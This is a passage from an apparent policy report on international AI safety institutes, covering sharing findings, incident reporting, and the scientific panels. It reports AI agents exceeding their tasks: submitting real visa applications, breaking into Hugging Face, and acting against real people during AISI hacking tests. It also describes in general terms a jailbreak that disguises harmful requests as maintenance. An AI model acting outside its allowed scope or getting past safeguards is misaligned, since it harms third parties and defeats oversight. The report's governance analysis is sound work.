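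A conflict between two governments would be worse. If Britain had required tests before sale in September 2026, Anthropic would have faced a British law requiring access and an American request to refuse it. It might well have delayed its British launch, leaving AISI still without the model. A condition on sales also doesn't cover models that a company never sells. METR's pilot study covered AI agents that developers use internally, and a developer could run such agents for months before offering anything to a customer.

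## What should institutes share with each other, and with whom?

An institute with inside access to a model may hold a working method for getting past the model's protections, details of how the developer trained it, and test questions that took experts months to write. Much of this could help other institutes, but it could also help criminals and the developer's competitors.

### What an institute holds

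The case for sharing depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much another institute would gain.

| What the institute holds | Harm if it leaks | Value to other institutes | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test methods | Low | High | Public |
| Test code | Usually low | High, because it saves work | Public |
| Private test questions | Developers can train on them and spoil the test | High for repeating a test | Institutes that run the test |
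| Scores | Low after release; before it, rivals and investors could profit | High | Public, after release |
| Hazardous outputs | Very high | Low | Developer, host government and a few specialists |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | High until someone fixes them | High, because other models may share them | A few institutes at first |
| Company secrets | High for the company | Usually low | The institute that received them |
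| Incident reports | Depends on the detail | High if they arrive quickly | All members, in a short version |

Hazardous outputs are the easiest to decide about. If a model has written working instructions for a weapon, another institute needs to know that this happened but has little use for the instructions. Scores are harder to decide about, because attackers can use a high hacking score to choose among models that anyone can download.

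*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts the two institutes' information by whether it is proprietary and whether it would help a rival or an attacker. Thurnherr recommends that the institutes share evaluation standards, software for running tests and definitions of an AI incident by default, because these raise neither concern. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed test methods and the results for released models. Thurnherr would keep results for unreleased models out of the Network for now, though the institutes might share them with a trusted ally.

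That last rule is hard to accept as it stands, because a result is most useful before release, while the developer can still fix the model. It also looks only at how many people hold a secret and ignores how long the secret stays dangerous. Suppose each institute has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* institutes leaks it within *t* years is

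*1 − 0.98^(nt)*

If each institute independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking shared material in a year, the chance of at least one leak among ten institutes is about 64 per cent over five years but 1.7 per cent over one month. Nobody knows the real leak rate, and the least careful institute would probably account for much of the risk. Still, private test questions that have to last for years need much tighter limits on sharing than a weakness that the developer will fix within weeks.

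Sharing can do harm even if nothing leaks. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which every institute relies on the same methods and so makes the same mistakes. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes each wrote their own test software and got quite different scores for the same model. If South Korea had used Singapore's code, the scores might well have matched, and neither institute would have learned how much they depended on the software. So institutes should publish their code, but should sometimes repeat each other's tests without using it.

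### The Canadian case for openness

The Canadian institute wants evaluators to publish as much as they safely can. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in July 2026, the institute writes that "the default posture should be to maximize transparency". The Network's members had already agreed on most of its minimum requirements, such as describing methods and stating uncertainty, but the institute also wants evaluators to disclose their ties to the developer.

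The institute makes three exceptions. Evaluators should withhold question sets that contain dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a chemical weapon, and describe how they built and checked the questions instead. They should also withhold techniques for defeating a model's protections. The third exception is for ordinary test questions that could end up in training data. Evaluators have to hold back a large share of these, because a developer can use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. They can also use the hidden questions as a check, since a model that does much better on the published ones was probably trained on them.

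Canada's ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers themselves. It counts the Network's members among the trusted bodies that could receive details of a successful attack on a model's protections. But the members differ greatly in size and security, and ISED doesn't discuss when each audience should learn of a finding or whether that audience may share it.

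A weakness of selective disclosure is that the withheld parts may be the ones a sceptic most wants to see. An institute could use the exceptions to hide a badly designed test. It would help if each report stated what the institute had withheld and under which exception, and if a second institute could read the full version.

### What governments have agreed to share

The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 is the broadest agreement on sharing so far. The Dutch government lists the signatories:

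- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

The United States and China did not sign the declaration, nor did Google, Meta, Amazon or xAI. Two leading American developers support it, but the US government, which asked them in September to stop sharing models with Britain, does not.

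Besides publishing non-sensitive findings in a standard format, the signatories want to create a shared public repository, which they suggest could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results and red-teaming protocols. Including the protocols is hard to reconcile with the Canadian advice, since a red-teaming protocol can amount to instructions for attacking a model, yet Canada signed the declaration. Someone will have to define "non-sensitive" before the repository opens.

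The signatories also committed to early warning systems. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in sharing timely information about serious ones, including between governments. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories did not create a new mechanism for exchanging incident reports and spoke only of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

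More sensitive material seems to travel between pairs of governments. Britain and Canada renewed an agreement between their institutes on 13 October 2026 (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). They plan regular exchanges on what frontier models can do, and will share sensitive reports "through appropriate Five Eyes channels". The Five Eyes are the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The two governments are also "exploring" staff exchanges, which is slightly disappointing, because they had already promised to make secondments easier in their original agreement of May 2024 (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*).

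Britain has made similar arrangements with other countries. AISI announced an agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Its April 2024 agreement with the American institute even covered sharing access to models, but that did not prevent the White House's request in September 2026.

### Reporting incidents

Governments often learn of a model's misbehavior only because the developer tells them. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's website, one in May and the rest in August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications.

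A day later the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on advanced AI, told all AI companies that they must report such incidents and remedy any harm. It called this a national security obligation but named no penalty (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of building a reporting system. At its first formal meeting on 15 October, it discussed no new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force's 120-day period ends in mid-February 2027.

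As of 30 November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Trump's AI task force has discussed getting critical industries to report attacks that use AI. But the US law on sharing cyber threat information is due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026).

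Laws elsewhere have gaps too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. The public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers and voluntary disclosures, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

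The Network could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident. A definition based on damage would leave out the visa applications, which caused none. It would be better to count any case in which a model acts outside its task on someone else's system. This would produce more reports, many of them trivial, but even those show what a more capable model might do. Members would also have to agree to share the reports they receive. Under the American rule, companies report to the American government, and no other member of the Network is entitled to see those reports.

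### When an institute has the accident

AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 went beyond a hacking exercise, was part of a larger test of multiple models. Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the test's 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, dates this activity to between 25 and 28 July. General security monitoring raised the alarm, because AISI had no monitoring on the test itself, and staff contained the activity within about an hour of noticing it. AISI contacted the people affected, found no evidence of real-world harm and planned an outside review by METR.

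AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened its control of internet access, started to monitor tests as they run and reassessed how it designs them, and it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

AISI was admirably open about this, and nobody has reported that a developer withdrew a model as a result. But its disclosure in August may have come too late for other testers. AISI says its set-up, which allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' filters, had been common practice, so other institutes could have been running the same risk that week. AISI describes contacting the affected parties and working with the developers, but does not mention warning the Network.

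The members need common rules for such cases, which might look like this:

- An institute that loses control of a test warns all the others within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.
- Agents get no internet access unless a named person has approved it, and someone who can stop the test watches it live.
- An outsider investigates every serious incident, and the institute publishes the findings after removing anything that would help an attacker.
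- Everyone who received a result that turns out to be wrong also receives the correction.

The last rule matters because a fault in a test can make its scores unreliable as well as weaken its security. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by permitted means. A score from those runs would be a poor measure of the model's ability. To correct such a score, an institute has to know who relies on it, so it should keep a list of recipients for every result it shares.

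### One finding, four audiences

Suppose the British institute is testing an unreleased model from an American developer. Its testers discover that if they disguise a harmful request as routine maintenance, they get past the model's protections in 18 of 20 attempts. The model then writes a working attack on software that many hospitals use. The finding includes a score, a weakness in the safeguards, a hazardous output and a fact about an unreleased product, so only the developer and its government should get all of it. The members could divide it up as follows:

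| Audience | What it receives | When | Who may pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and host government | Everything, including the transcripts and the attack | Within 24 hours | The developer, to staff who are fixing the model; the government, to agencies that defend computer systems |
| Cleared members | The disguise, in enough detail to try it on other models, but not the attack | Within 7 days | Nobody without the British institute's consent |
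| All members | A warning about this type of disguise, with its seriousness but not the developer's name | Within 14 days | Each institute, to its own ministers and cyber-defence agency |
| Public | The model's name, the score, the general method, what the institute withheld and whether the developer has fixed the problem | After the fix, or after 30 days at the latest unless the institute grants an extension | Anyone |

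On the first day, the British institute should also tell the company that makes the hospital software about the flaw, because criminals might find it with another model. The company needs a description of the flaw but doesn't have to know which model wrote the attack.

Cleared members receive the disguise because a trick that works on one model often works on others. If the Japanese institute tries it on three more models and it works on two, the developers of those two models and their governments should get the full details of their own cases. An institute with only a few staff may never receive the disguise, but it can learn what to look for from the general warning.

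The public report would say that 18 of 20 attempts succeeded, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 70 to 97 per cent. Hospitals could use this to decide how urgently to install an update, without needing the wording of the request.

Clearance should depend on an institute's security, not on its government's alliances. An outside team could inspect each institute that applies, and staff could accept a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave, as IAEA employees do. Kenya's institute could then qualify, and Britain's could lose its clearance for a few months after an incident like the one in July.

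The scheme works less well for models that anyone can download. The developer can improve the next version, but nobody can recall the copies already in use, so the disguise may remain dangerous for years. In that case the institutes should keep the exact wording to themselves indefinitely and concentrate on getting the hospital software repaired.

### Who owns a finding, and how long can it wait?

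It would be more sensible for the institute to own its scores and conclusions, even though developers own their models and may feel that they own whatever a tester learns from them. The developer would keep control of the secrets it handed over. It could correct factual mistakes and ask the institute to remove a secret, but it could not change or veto the conclusions. The two sides should put this in writing before testing starts, because agreeing will be much harder once there is an embarrassing result.

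Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that AISI depends on developers' goodwill, and Thurnherr warns that companies may withhold information from an institute that shares too widely. A developer that dislikes an institute's sharing terms can withhold its next model. If all ten members used the same terms, the developer could not seek looser terms from another institute. It could still refuse them all, but the refusal would be conspicuous, and the members could make it public.

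The host government may also claim control over the finding. In the hospital example, American officials might want to keep the attack secret so that their own agencies could use it. They should be able to ask for a delay on security grounds, but the British institute should decide, and the other members should know about any delay and who asked for it. The American government could still put pressure on Britain privately, but that would be harder to hide if eight other members knew about the request.

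Software security offers a precedent for the time limit. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. In a 2025 post, *From bugs to bypasses*, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far such practices suit AI safeguards.

Thirty days seems a reasonable default for fixing most weaknesses in an AI model's safeguards. Ninety is too long, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can change a filter without asking users to install anything, and after three months it may have replaced the model altogether. The institute could extend the deadline once, to 90 days, if someone other than the developer needs the time, such as hospitals, which are often slow to update their software.

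The deadline for fixing a weakness should be counted from the day the developer receives the finding, even if it later postpones the release. Otherwise, a company could avoid publication indefinitely by keeping the model for its own staff. If the developer misses the deadline, the institute should publish that the weakness exists but not how to exploit it. Developers will object, correctly, that even this tells attackers where to look. But without a deadline, a developer has little reason to hurry with a repair that delays its launch.

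### Sharing with intelligence partners

The British and Canadian plan to use Five Eyes channels leaves out six of the Network's ten members: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. These members may suspect that they are getting a less complete version of each finding. Developers outside the Five Eyes countries may worry that a test of their model will help a foreign spy agency. Iraq made a similar complaint about UNSCOM.

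This fear is more reasonable for AI findings than it was for the findings of most nuclear inspections, because an intelligence agency could use a method for making a model write working attacks, whereas it couldn't attack anyone with a measurement of plutonium.

Britain and Canada can fairly reply that intelligence agencies already have secure ways to send secrets, and that their specialists can judge whether a weapon design or a piece of attack code would work. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped AISI rebuild its own security after the July incident. If the host government receives every serious finding about its developers' models, its agencies will probably see it whichever channel the institutes use.

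These are good reasons to use the channels for a small number of dangerous findings, but they don't justify giving Five Eyes partners better information than other institutes with the same clearance. Cleared members should receive each finding on the same day as the partners. The Network could also publish how many findings went to intelligence agencies each year, and require those agencies to use them only for defence. Outsiders couldn't check whether the agencies complied, so some developers will refuse to be tested on these terms.

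## Should the same body test models, assess the science and set standards?

A minister who learns that a disguised request got past one model's safeguards in 18 of 20 attempts will also want to know whether other research supports the result, whether the test was fair, and whether the government should act. The testers can answer some of these questions, but they are not obviously the right people to answer all of them.

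Different bodies now handle the four tasks involved:

| Task | Who does it now | Usual pace | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | National institutes, developers, outside evaluators such as METR | Weeks | Whoever ran the test |
| Assessing research | The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the International AI Safety Report | Two months to a year | The scientists who write the report |
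| Setting standards | ISO and IEC, other standards bodies, the Network through its guidance | Years for ISO and IEC, months for the Network | National delegations, or the Network's members |
| Deciding what to do | Governments, and developers for their own models | Varies | Ministers, legislatures and company boards |

ISO and IEC are private international organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, is the most established group writing AI standards, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024).

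Governments separate these roles less clearly. The American institute belongs to a standards agency, so the same organisation tests models and drafts guidance on how to test them. The EU's AI Office oversees the writing of standards for the AI Act, and the European Commission, which it is part of, can evaluate models and fine their developers.

### The UN panel

In September 2024 UN advisers called for a group of AI scientists modelled on the IPCC, according to The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a rather different body. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), 40 experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report reviewing existing research, plus shorter thematic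 briefs when they see a need. They may not cover military AI, and governments have no right to approve the text.

The UN invited applications and required candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and Secretary-General Guterres then recommended 40, with no more than two of the same nationality or affiliation. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, while Russia, Iran and Israel have one each.

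The UN General Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records a vote of 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American delegate called the panel and its accompanying forum a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to state institutions. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

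The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel describes the report as a "broad consensus", which no member has to endorse in every detail. The report covers seven fields, from the economy to child safety, and the panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later. On testing, the panel found that government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share, so assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

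The members also described existing forums, including the Network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc", and called a UN-based platform for dialogue "one promising option". These statements come fairly close to prescribing policy, which the UN panel is not supposed to do.

The first thematic brief followed on 21 September and examined how AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face that summer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the press release for the brief, lists three conditions that could lead people to lose control of an AI system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in this incident. It saw the immediate lesson as that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods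 can give agents goals of their own. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

### The International AI Safety Report

The other main assessment is older. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who also co-chairs the UN panel, leads it. The second and latest edition, published in February 2026, was narrowed to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel, and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

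The more than 30 people who wrote the report had full discretion over its content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave "technical feedback only" on a draft. The British institute, AISI, provides the secretariat together with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

Governments appoint the UN panel's members but have no formal part in reviewing its drafts, though they can give their views at up to two General Assembly sessions a year. For the Safety Report, governments' nominees review the draft but don't choose the writers. Delegations can hold up a sentence at the IPCC, but not in either of these assessments.

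This lets the scientists write more bluntly, but it also means no government has accepted their findings. The United States voted against the UN panel's membership, and the Safety Report's published list of countries with nominees on its advisory panel includes China but not the United States. Nobody can cite either report as something the American government agreed to.

### Nine weeks or six years

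The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, is dated 21 July. OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on 26 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). The UN panel's brief came out 26 days after OpenAI's report and 62 days after the OECD entry. The IPCC normally gives experts eight weeks, almost as long, just to comment on a first draft, and its full cycle takes five to seven years.

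A cycle that long would be too slow for much of AI. The UN panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace, a published figure would be too low by a factor of three to eight after one year and more than 1,000 after six years.

The Safety Report's leaders found even an annual edition too slow, so they added shorter "Key Updates", as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. They published the first on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

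Readers lose some protection when a panel publishes quickly. The UN panel issued its brief as an "advance unedited version", which in UN usage means that the organisation's editors had not finished with it. Unfinished editing matters little, but a lack of outside review would be more serious, and the press release mentions none. It does include the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". The panel drew on wider research as well as the incident, but this is still a sweeping conclusion, and a reviewer would probably have asked how confident the members were.

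A company's account of an incident can also change after publication. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its account of the incident, and later clarified that incidents involving AISI and another organisation, Irregular, were separate. Dubach sees nothing wrong with such changes if they are dated and made openly. But scientists who write within weeks of an incident depend on accounts that the company may still be revising.

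The UN panel could keep its speed and do most of the review afterwards, under rules like these:

- Each brief gives the date on which the authors stopped considering new evidence, and marks any finding that depends only on a company's own account.
- Outside experts have eight weeks after publication to comment. The panel handles the comments as the IPCC does, with published replies and review editors.
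- Within six months the panel issues a reviewed version, lists the changes and keeps the original online.
- If someone corrects a fact that the brief relies on, the panel adds a dated note within a week, even if it has not yet decided whether its conclusion changes.

These rules would not fully solve the problem, because the first version gets most of the attention. The panel released its brief as world leaders gathered in New York, and far fewer of them would read a corrected version the following March. The panel should therefore save its broadest conclusions for the reviewed version and use the fast version to establish what happened.

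### What people have proposed

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) outlines four possible institutions. A commission would assess the science, and a governance organisation would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to AI, and a fourth would do large-scale safety research, somewhat like the particle physics laboratory CERN.

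They wanted a "clear buffer" between the commission's experts and policymakers, because governments would push the findings towards their own interests. The IPCC can rely on a large body of climate research when this happens, but a commission on advanced AI would have much less research to draw on.

They put standards and monitoring together, though, and thought the commission and the research project made an "obvious pairing", so their scheme doesn't support giving every task its own institution.

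*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) argued for two parallel assessments. The UN would run a slow, broad process in which governments helped to write the report, much as they do at the IPCC. Independent scientists would publish a narrower report on advanced AI at least once a year. The paper argued that a single report could not serve both purposes, because involving governments wins their support but makes the report slower and less clear.

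The UN set up a panel led by scientists instead of following this advice, so there are now two fairly independent assessments and no process in which governments negotiate the findings. The nearest substitute is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days at which the panel presents its report. The chairs of the second Dialogue, in May 2027, are supposed to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Such understandings would be much less than an approved summary, but they could give governments a starting point.

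Pouget and colleagues also considered which organisation should host the scientists' report. They rated the institutes' network weak on global inclusiveness but strong on robustness, meaning that political disputes were unlikely to distort its work. The robustness rating now looks too high, given the American request to withhold new models from AISI.

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* compares three groups of countries that could set standards. The signatories of the Seoul declaration could move fast and have the expertise, but much of the world would not see their standards as legitimate. A group built around the United States and China would be slower and somewhat more legitimate. SC 42, with its broad membership, has the most legitimacy but is the slowest and has the least expertise in frontier AI. The paper recommends using all three for different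 purposes, for example the first for safety thresholds and the second for incident response plans.

Others prefer a single agency. Ho and colleagues cite 2023 proposals for an international authority by OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and by the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel. Another call for a new international institution came in September 2026. One agency could turn a worrying test result into a better standard and then check whether developers followed it, without waiting for three other organisations to meet. The IAEA shows that one agency can do several jobs, but even there a board of governments makes the decisions, based on the inspectors' reports.

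### The case for keeping the tasks apart

The usual argument for separation is that people shouldn't judge their own work. An institute that writes the standard for hacking tests will tend to favour the methods it already uses. If it also writes the scientific assessment, it decides how much weight its own results deserve. AISI has this problem in a mild form. It had a serious accident in its hacking tests in July 2026, and it helps run the secretariat of a report that covers how reliable such tests are. The report's writers are independent, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it.

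A stronger reason to separate testing from scientific assessment is that they need different members. A scientific assessment benefits from having Chinese, Russian and Iranian members because their governments will then find it harder to dismiss. A testing team with the same members would probably never get access to an unreleased American model. A body that did both jobs would have to give up either that access or its broad membership.

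Separating the tasks also limits the damage when politics disrupts one of them. The UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face incident in the same week that the White House's request became public. The dispute stopped some tests but not the assessment. If a single agency had been responsible for both, American objections to the UN's role in AI could have delayed both.

### The case for combining them

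Few people can do this work, and the same people often hold several roles. Bengio leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026). At least four of that committee's 14 members also contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, as did two of the Consensus's three lead writers. Two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are senior advisers to the Safety Report.

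The overlap helps the projects avoid duplication, but it takes up the experts' time. It may also lead readers to mistake agreement among the three documents for three independent confirmations, which would be stronger evidence.

Assessors also need first-hand evidence. Pouget and colleagues note that the Safety Report's interim edition relied entirely on published sources and had no way to use confidential company data. They considered AISI's knowledgeable secretariat a significant advantage and doubted that the UN could easily build a similar one. Scientists who have never tried to draw out a model's full abilities may trust a low score too much.

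These are good arguments for sharing staff, but they don't require a single institution. Institutes could lend testers to the UN panel or the Safety Report for six months at a time. The testers could explain methods and draft technical passages, as long as they had no say over how the assessors judged results from the testers' own institutes. The institutes would lose some capacity while their staff were away, so the Network's smaller members might be able to lend someone only every few years.

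Responsibility for standards could be divided by how fast they go out of date. ISO and IEC typically revise a standard every five years and charge for most of them, so they are poorly suited to publishing advice on prompts or computing limits. They could take over the stable parts of the Network's guidance, such as those on record-keeping and reporting uncertainty, once several institutes had used them successfully. The Network would keep the rest, revise it as often as necessary and publish it for free.

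### What testers should hand to assessors

Institutes' reports differ in format and often leave out what an assessor most needs, so an institute could instead send the UN panel a two-page evidence statement for each important finding. The statement would give the question, the exact model and date, the kind of access the testers had, the result with its uncertainty, and how confident the testers were that they had seen the model's best performance. It would also list what the institute had withheld, any ties to the developer, and whether anyone else had repeated the test.

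The assessors would still have to decide how much weight to give a result when they could not see the tasks or transcripts behind it. They could use a scale like this:

| Who has checked the full record | How assessors cite the result | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can, because it is public | As ordinary evidence | Any finding |
| Two assessors, in confidence | With their names and what they checked | A main finding, marked as partly confidential |
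| A second institute | As a result that two named institutes vouch for | A main finding, if public evidence points the same way |
| Nobody outside the first institute | As that institute's claim | Background only |

The second row requires fairly little of the readers. Suppose two assessors read 20 randomly chosen transcripts from a confidential test of 50 tasks. If the institute had graded six of the 50 wrongly, the assessors would have about a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one mistake. With two wrong grades the chance would fall to 64 per cent, but two mistakes in 50 would rarely change the conclusion. They could not tell from the transcripts whether better prompts would have produced a higher score, so they should say that they checked the grading but not the elicitation.

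Choosing the readers would be awkward, because an American developer would be unlikely to let a Russian panel member read transcripts of successful attacks, and the Russian member may not trust two readers from NATO countries. The panel could propose readers, let the institute refuse some, and publish the number of refusals. If an institute accepted only its government's allies, the panel could move the result down to the third row.

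Deadlines would help too. The panel's next annual report is due for the Dialogue in May 2027, so institutes could send their statements by the end of January. After an incident, they could send a first statement within two weeks. Pouget and colleagues warn that linking two processes lets a delay in one hold up the other, so the panel should publish on time with whatever statements it has received.

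Assessors can also suggest what the institutes should test. The panel's preliminary report lists questions that the evidence is too thin to answer confidently, including how much AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Human uplift studies address part of that question, and the Network could divide them among members with the right laboratories and security. The institutes should be free to decline such suggestions, because they also answer to their own governments.

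The UN panel's mandate excludes the military domain, and its members have applied that exclusion to the military aspects of chemical and biological misuse. So an institute that tests models with its country's defence agencies may have results that the panel can't use. The International AI Safety Report has a chapter on biological and chemical risks and could include those results if the institute can release enough to cite.

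## Who should belong to the network, and can rival powers both take part?

A group of allies can share more than a group that includes rivals, but outsiders have less reason to believe the allies' findings. Each member has to trust every other member with whatever the whole group shares. The Network's ten members make 45 pairs, and 40 members would make 780, so a larger group is much more likely to include two governments that distrust each other. But if the Network stays at ten, most of the world's governments will have no say in how it tests models that their citizens use.

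### A club, a universal body or tiers

Before the Network's first meeting in 2024, CSIS argued for a club of capable countries. Under its plan, any country could apply, but it would first have to show that it had the expertise and staff to contribute. Even a friendly government makes working together harder if it lacks experts. Members that contributed more time and money would have more say, which CSIS expected to favour the United States and Britain. CSIS also argued for American leadership on grounds of national interest, because the Network's practices would mostly affect American companies.

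Supporters of a universal body argue that countries outside the Network also face the risks of AI. An attacker could use a model from California or Hangzhou against a hospital in Zambia, whose government has no seat in the Network. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

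*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) proposed a compromise with three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members, with votes and access to everything the Network shares. Countries new to the subject would be associates, which could join working groups and see some of the material but not vote. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers on particular projects.

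China could be an associate in this scheme, or individual Chinese institutions could be observers. Britain did something similar at the Bletchley summit, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Adan and colleagues also liked short trial projects, because a failed collaboration would end with the project.

The United States has taken a smaller role than these plans proposed. CSIS wanted it to earn the leadership, and Adan and colleagues suggested permanent American and British places in a small secretariat. Britain now coordinates the Network, the United States sat out the third joint exercise, and in September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site from the same period as the plans, was more prescient, warning institutes not to rely too heavily on each other in critical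 areas because a political shift could end the cooperation.

But Adan and colleagues were right to advise against sharing unreleased models across the whole Network. One of their reasons was that developers cooperate with governments that can put pressure on them, which the Network can't do. In September the developers' own government showed how strong that pressure can be.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

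The American government treats the Network partly as a way to promote its own approach to AI. NIST said in February 2026 that, besides countering authoritarian influence, the American institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. A Chinese official would probably not see this as an invitation to join, even though other members surely pursue their own interests too.

China's counterpart to the institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched in February 2025. It is a coalition rather than a single government laboratory, and its members include Tsinghua University and CAICT, an industry ministry think tank with its own testing platform. Adan and colleagues had already suggested CAICT and a Tsinghua institute as possible partners, so the Network has an obvious body to invite. It is less clear whether the association could commit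 the Chinese government to anything or get Chinese developers to hand over unreleased models.

China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Brazil, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Russia and South Africa. India's World pointed out that no Western or strongly Western-aligned country was among the founders. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to 北京日报's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications.

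The functions in WAICO's agreement include training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, aligning technical standards and encouraging open-source work, but not testing models, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. WAICO therefore competes with the Network mainly for influence over standards and for the attention of poorer countries.

Each side accuses the other, not unreasonably, of building a bloc. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026) summarises a Chinese research institute's complaint that the United States relies on export controls and small, exclusive groups. SESEC asks whether WAICO's open membership will lead to genuine pluralism or to countries adopting Chinese-led standards.

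The American and Chinese governments do talk about AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that they agreed on a new round of safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington useful insight into China's advances and weaknesses. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented Chinese officials in New York with a proposal for an alert system for serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that the proposal left out export controls on chips, probably the most divisive subject.

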